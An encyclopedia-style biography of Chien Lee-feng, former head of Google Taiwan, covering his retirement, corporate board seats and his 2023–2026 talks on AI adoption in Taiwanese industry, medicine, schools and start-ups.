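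Executives more senior than Chien presented most of Google's large investments in Taiwan. Lee spoke for Google when it founded the centre, Pichai announced the Chrome OS expansion, and Alegre explained the data centre. The HTC engineers joined a hardware division run by Rick Osterloh in the United States. Wang and Shen reported in *Google to build new R&D center in Taiwan* that Osterloh also presented the New Taipei campus as part of Google's hardware strategy. Google's Chinese-language blog attributes the company's "AI-first" strategy to Pichai and describes Taiwan as a natural place to carry it out because it already had software and hardware teams and data centres.

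Who announces a decision is only indirect evidence of who made it. Chien may have argued for some of these investments, and Google presumably consulted him about hiring and office space, but purchases and buildings on this scale would normally need approval from headquarters. He had more direct influence over whom the office hired in its first years and how its engineering teams developed. He probably also helped shape its work with Taiwanese universities, where he had spent much of his earlier career.

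Chien also mentored start-ups and young entrepreneurs while at Google, according to Mash.

### Retirement and successor

Chien is much more likely to have retired in early 2020 than in 2019, the year some accounts give. Mash wrote on 11 February 2020 that he had "recently announced" his retirement after 14 years as managing director, which fits his start in March 2006. Later biographies also give 2020. He may have decided to retire in 2019, which could explain the earlier date. By the time of Mash's report, he had agreed to join the boards of two Taiwanese AI companies, Appier and iKala.

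Jason Ma, who had worked on computing platforms and cloud technology at Google's headquarters in California, is the closest match for a successor. InnoVEX's *2022 speaker* (2022), a biography for a Taipei start-up exhibition, gives his title as Engineering Director and lists his duties as overseeing Google Taiwan's growth and business management and leading several research projects. A later biography, in *Google 講者* ("Google speakers"), describes almost the same job but ties it more closely to Chrome OS. Neither biography mentions Chien, so it is unclear whether Ma took over directly from him.

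The business side again had its own head. In December 2021, DIGITIMES gave Tina Lin's title as managing director of sales and operations, so a managing director at Google Taiwan did not necessarily run the whole office.

Google opened the New Taipei campus in January 2021, and *Our newest hardware office in Taiwan* (Peng, 2024) announced a second building there in April 2024. In November 2025 Google added a Taipei office for several hundred people, its largest AI infrastructure hardware engineering centre outside the United States, according to its post *We're opening a new hardware engineering hub in Taipei* (2025). Google Taiwan celebrated its twentieth anniversary at a press event on 4 March 2026 (Liao, *Pichai congratulates Google Taiwan's 20th anniversary, eyes AI era milestones*).

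## Company boards, government advice and public speaking on AI since 2020

After retiring from Google in early 2020, Chien joined the boards of several Taiwanese companies. Most of these seats are independent directorships, held by people who oversee a company without managing it or owning a major stake. NPUST's biography from early 2026 lists the most seats but gives no start dates. Most of the dates in the table come from Zonebourse, a French financial data site, rather than from the companies' filings.

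| Company | Business | Chien's role | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appier | AI software for marketing | independent director | February 2019 or early 2020 |
| iKala | AI and data analysis for businesses | director | February 2020 |
| Airoha | chips for wireless devices | independent director | June 2022 |
| Uni-President | food, animal feed and convenience stores | independent director | June 2023 |
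| KKday | online booking of tours and other travel activities | independent director | not given |
| ASUS | computers and computer parts | independent director | not given |
| Chunghwa Telecom | telephone and internet services | director representing the government's shares | not given |

Chien probably joined the boards of Appier and iKala in early 2020. In February 2020 Mash described both seats as still to come, and Zonebourse dates the iKala seat to that month. However, Zonebourse and The Org, a site that collects company profiles, date the Appier seat to February 2019, when Chien was still running Google's office. Chien was on Appier's board when the company listed its shares in Tokyo in 2021. Chien also sits on Appier's audit and supervisory committee, a group of directors that monitors the management. Taiwan AI Academy's 2025 biography describes Appier as Taiwan's first AI unicorn,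 a term for a start-up worth at least US$1 billion.

Outside these companies, Chien is an executive director of the Institute for Information Industry, a government-backed organisation that promotes Taiwan's IT sector. He is also an adjunct professor at National Taiwan University's school of international political economy, and advises the economic development committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. According to Taiwan AI Academy, he co-founded an angel fund, which invests in very young companies.

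Only the cabinet role is confirmed for late 2026. In *AI創業為何有人成功、有人失敗？*, a 19 November article for the technology magazine Business Next (數位時代), 郭采樺 (2026) identified Chien as the committee's adviser on the innovation economy. The other posts on NPUST's list were current early in 2026. The list omits iKala, although Taiwan AI Academy still counted it among his boards in September 2025. He may have left in between, or the list may be incomplete.

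Chien recommends in most of his talks that businesses adopt AI, which benefits several of these companies. Appier and iKala sell AI software, and ASUS sells computers that run it. The angel fund may also give him a direct financial interest in start-ups.

### Early comments on language models

On 15 September 2023 Chien spoke at Taiwan AI Academy's conference about the technical and industrial changes that generative AI had set off. His views on the technology are clearer in a radio interview, which Taiwan FactCheck Center summarised in an undated article, *AI讓我們八十分才算及格!*. The article probably dates from 2023 or soon after, since Chien describes ChatGPT as having no up-to-date information.

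The Chinese word for computer, 電腦, means "electric brain", and Chien said the name had only now become accurate. Early computers did arithmetic and could not improve themselves, whereas training a large language model adjusts the strength of the connections in its neural network to improve its answers. Chien added that models also learn from exchanges with users. This is only loosely true, because conversations do not normally change the model, although the developer may use them to train a later version.

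Chien compared ChatGPT to an advanced search engine that reads and organises the material for its users and takes instructions in ordinary language. He warned that it was no use for looking up train times and could make up an answer when it had no relevant data. Chatbots can now search the web, so outdated answers are less of a problem.

He also found the models too American, because most of their training material came from the United States. He said Taiwan should try to develop specialised local models, or train existing ones further on local material, to avoid "outsourcing the brain". His examples were law, which differs from country to country, and teaching, where a foreign model might guide pupils in ways that do not suit Taiwan's schools or culture.

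Chien expected AI to affect 300 million white-collar workers, but not necessarily to replace them. He reasoned that AI makes competent work easy to produce, so people will expect better work and the pass mark will rise to 80 out of 100. To stay above it, workers would need deeper expertise or knowledge of more than one field.

By 2025 he was speaking more about Taiwan's economy. According to an article listed in DIGITIMES's *News tagged Google Taiwan*, Chien saw Donald Trump's tariffs that May as an opportunity for Taiwanese manufacturers to transform themselves with AI, while many economists were describing the tariffs as a global crisis. On 9 September he joined Su Chun-jung and Jen-Ran Chen on Taiwan AI Academy's panel about the country's AI policy choices.

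### Hardware income as an entry ticket

Chien set out his main economic argument on 25 June 2026 in a lecture at China Medical University. The detailed account is the university's press release, which the Central News Agency distributed as *Google台灣區前總經理簡立峰受邀中醫大演講「AI賦能與未來人才」* (2026). The release is promotional in tone and may make some of his remarks sound more pointed than they were.

Chien argues that Taiwan has been fortunate, because worldwide demand for AI hardware and the rivalry between the United States and China have both favoured its manufacturers. According to the press release, the value of Taiwan's stock market rose from NT$20–30 trillion after the pandemic to NT$134 trillion. Chien regards this as an entry ticket that gives Taiwan the means to invest, but he thinks lasting growth has to come from what he calls industrial adoption of AI (產業AI化), the use of AI throughout existing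 industries, especially in their research and development. He distinguishes this from an AI industry that builds the underlying models.

The stock market figures are weaker evidence than they look. The press release says Taiwan has three to four times its former resources, but a rise from under NT$30 trillion to NT$134 trillion is more than fourfold. Share prices can also fall, and the gains belong to shareholders, who may not invest them in Taiwanese hospitals or factories.

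Chien thinks adoption is urgent because of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out a task in several steps instead of only answering questions. He expects them to lower the price of expensive professional services. According to the press release, Morgan Stanley has used AI to shrink its teams of analysts while multiplying their output, but the release gives no figures.

### A virtual hospital

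One of his two main examples was medicine, which Chien considers especially exposed to AI agents because its professionals are well paid and it produces huge amounts of data. He expects AI to begin with paperwork such as medical records and then take on specialised jobs, for instance as a virtual case manager that follows patients remotely around the clock and manages their medication. Eventually it would work through robots that could provide some physical care. He also expects simulation to cut drug development from ten years to five or less.

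Chien thinks existing hospitals are a bad place to try this on a large scale, because lives are at stake and changing one part of the system affects the rest. He advised the university's hospital managers to open a new hospital outside the system. Over the next five years, a leading medical group would gather staff with long clinical experience and enthusiasm for AI to build a virtual hospital. It would run entirely on data, with only about 1% of patients there in person. Medical experts would lead it rather than programmers, because the work depends on turning medical knowledge into instructions for AI.

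In a hospital like this, a patient with diabetes might send in blood sugar readings from home. The virtual case manager might detect that the readings were rising, check them against the patient's records and suggest a different dose. A doctor would then approve or reject the change.

That last step matters because Chien expects AI to make occasional mistakes. Today's models work with probabilities, as did the much simpler language models of his doctoral research. Doctors therefore have to judge an AI system's recommendations critically. This would limit the savings from a virtual hospital, which would still need enough experienced doctors to check the machine's work. Chien also believes that no algorithm can replace empathy and emotional care.

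To protect privacy, he suggested that hospitals build their own data centres or combine cloud services with on-site computers that could hold sensitive records. They could also convert data into vectors, lists of numbers that a program can compare without the original text. Vectors do not fully protect privacy, because they must preserve information about the patient to be useful.

None of these talks, interviews and articles includes a statement by Chien on AI regulation or the loss of human control over AI.

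A virtual hospital outside the existing system would still face the main difficulty with medical experiments, which is that they involve real patients. The press release does not explain who would license the hospital or answer for its mistakes. Its results might also be hard to apply elsewhere, because patients whom doctors can treat almost entirely remotely are probably less ill than those on a hospital ward.

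Existing institutions are also doing more with AI than his advice suggests. In March 2026 Google announced that it would work with Taiwan's health ministry on a nationwide AI health network, according to DIGITIMES. Chien said in November that National Taiwan University and its hospital planned to exhibit more than 100 smart medicine projects, many of them developed by doctors. But a hospital can probably adopt separate projects much more easily than the complete redesign he has in mind.

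### Schools

Chien's other example was education, where he also wanted experiments outside the system. Changing the official curriculum can take ten years, so he urged parents to support new kinds of schooling that could later serve as a model for reform.

He cited a prediction by technology leaders that within four years every child would be able to call up an AI tutor as clever as Einstein or Newton. Teachers would explain less and mentor more, while pupils would learn mainly by asking questions. He had already said in the radio interview that Taiwanese education is weak in this respect, with teachers setting the questions and pupils answering them. He told the medical university that one question and one answer is just copying, while ten rounds of questioning is learning and a hundred can produce something new.

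Chien suggested that teachers keep pupils from leaving their thinking to AI by testing them orally the next day on the reasoning behind their homework. Oral answers would be harder to fake than written ones, but at five minutes per pupil, testing a class of 30 would take two and a half hours.

In the radio interview, Chien recommended becoming either "T-shaped", with broad knowledge and one deep specialism, or "π-shaped", with two specialisms. By June 2026 he thought one specialism was no longer enough, because AI is already very good at single tasks and lets engineers do design work and marketing managers write code. He therefore objects to dividing high-school pupils early into science and humanities streams. He would also give more weight to sport and group activities, where children learn to lead and to deal with other people.

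### System integration and sovereign AI

On 21 July 2026 Chien spoke at the fiftieth-anniversary forum of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, a think tank. According to TechNews 科技新報's *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大！簡立峰點出毛利拉升、供應鏈擴張關鍵* (2026), he said some Taiwanese companies were moving from manufacturing alone into system integration, combining hardware and software into a complete system. Integrators can charge for design and service as well as equipment, so Chien expects them to earn higher profit margins and bring their suppliers more business.

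*台經院 50 週年高峰論壇智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣下一個50經濟藍圖* (陳, 2026) reports that Chien described Taiwan as changing from an "island of engineers" into an "island of international capital" that had to learn to invest its money well. (The article shares its text with the institute's press release, *台經院50週年論壇 智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣未來經濟藍圖* (中央社訊息平台, 2026).) Taiwan will have fewer workers because of its low birth rate, and Chien wants to make up for them with AI agents, robots, remote management and the network of Taiwanese businesspeople abroad.

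President Lai Ching-te put more emphasis on national capacity. He told the forum that the government would concentrate on national computing power and "sovereign AI" (AI that a country controls itself), as well as on training people and spreading development evenly. But he also promised to help small businesses adopt AI, and Chien had argued for local models in the radio interview, so they disagree mostly about priorities. Lai treats computing power and sovereign AI as national infrastructure, whereas Chien wants local models mainly for fields such as law and teaching, where foreign models fit badly, and expects most of the growth to come from elsewhere.

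Other speakers at the forum held views closer to Chien's. Economics minister Kung Ming-hsin said that Taiwan should do more than supply hardware and should extend its strengths to data and applications. Chang Chia-yuan, chief technology officer of the computer maker Quanta, warned that success in hardware could trap the country in old habits.

### From using AI to designing with it

Chien uses "adoption" to mean more than buying AI tools. In *AI人才缺口在哪？*, an October 2026 column for Business Next, Chien (2026) argues that Taiwanese companies are reasonably good at using AI but can't yet lead or design it. He compares them to someone who buys an air conditioner and installs it well, which is a useful skill but not a product they can sell to others.

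He thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people. Learning new tools quickly is an advantage now, but he expects it to matter less in three to five years, when creativity will set people apart. As an illustration, he guesses that 20 people in 100 learn very well but only one or two in several thousand are truly creative.

The column also raises the problem that if companies adopting AI stop hiring beginners because it can do their work, nobody will gain the experience to become a senior employee. Chien's solution is for schools to simulate the workplace, with pupils completing projects from as early as the first year of primary school and choosing the problems themselves. This might teach them how to carry out a task, but a school project rarely has a paying customer or serious consequences if it fails, so it could replace only part of what people learn in a first job.

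### Why Taiwan suits teams

On 19 November 2026, Chien told an audience at the Meet Taipei start-up festival to think of AI as a possible co-founder before looking for a human one. With AI doing much of the work, a founder can test many ideas quickly and cheaply, an approach he calls micro-entrepreneurship.

In China this has encouraged people to start companies alone. 郭采樺 reports official figures of more than 7 million new one-person companies there in 2025, and a survey in which 75% of such founders had no technical background. Chien gave the example of a merchant in the trading city of Yiwu who once sold only within China because of a lack of foreign languages, but can now use AI agents to serve customers in dozens of languages. In the United States, according to 數位時代's *EP 323. AI時代矽谷流行一人創業，但台灣適合團隊打拚，為什麼？* (2026), 19 of the 100 start-ups that the Silicon Valley accelerator Y Combinator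 selected that year had a single founder and no other staff.

Chien nevertheless advises strongly against one-person start-ups in Taiwan unless they target markets such as the United States or Japan from the start. The home market is too small for them to grow quickly, and Taiwan lacks the specialist services that support software companies in Silicon Valley. Taiwan's global businesses mostly involve hardware, which usually takes a team.

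The Yiwu example weakens the point about market size. If AI lets a small merchant in China sell worldwide, it should do the same for one in Taiwan, and Chien himself recommends this approach for Taiwanese service businesses. His case for teams is stronger where it rests on hardware, since one person with AI agents can write software but would struggle to design, test and manufacture a medical device.

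Chien suggests that start-ups add AI to equipment Taiwan already produces, for example in robotics, factories, transport and medicine, without having to make the hardware themselves. He also wants them to work with established companies, which have the customers, overseas offices and years of data that a new business lacks. Together they could use AI agents in research, for instance to screen drugs, develop materials or design chips. Taiwan's labour shortage creates another opportunity, because hotels and shops that cannot find staff have a reason to pay for AI that does the work.

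Chien attributes 80% of a successful start-up's advantage to knowledge of its field and 20% to skill with AI, because competitors can buy much the same AI tools and copy an idea within a day. He offered no data for this ratio, so it is best read as a rule of thumb. By this rule, a doctor who learns to use AI has an advantage over a programmer who knows little about medicine, and Chien would choose the leaders of the virtual hospital on the same basis.
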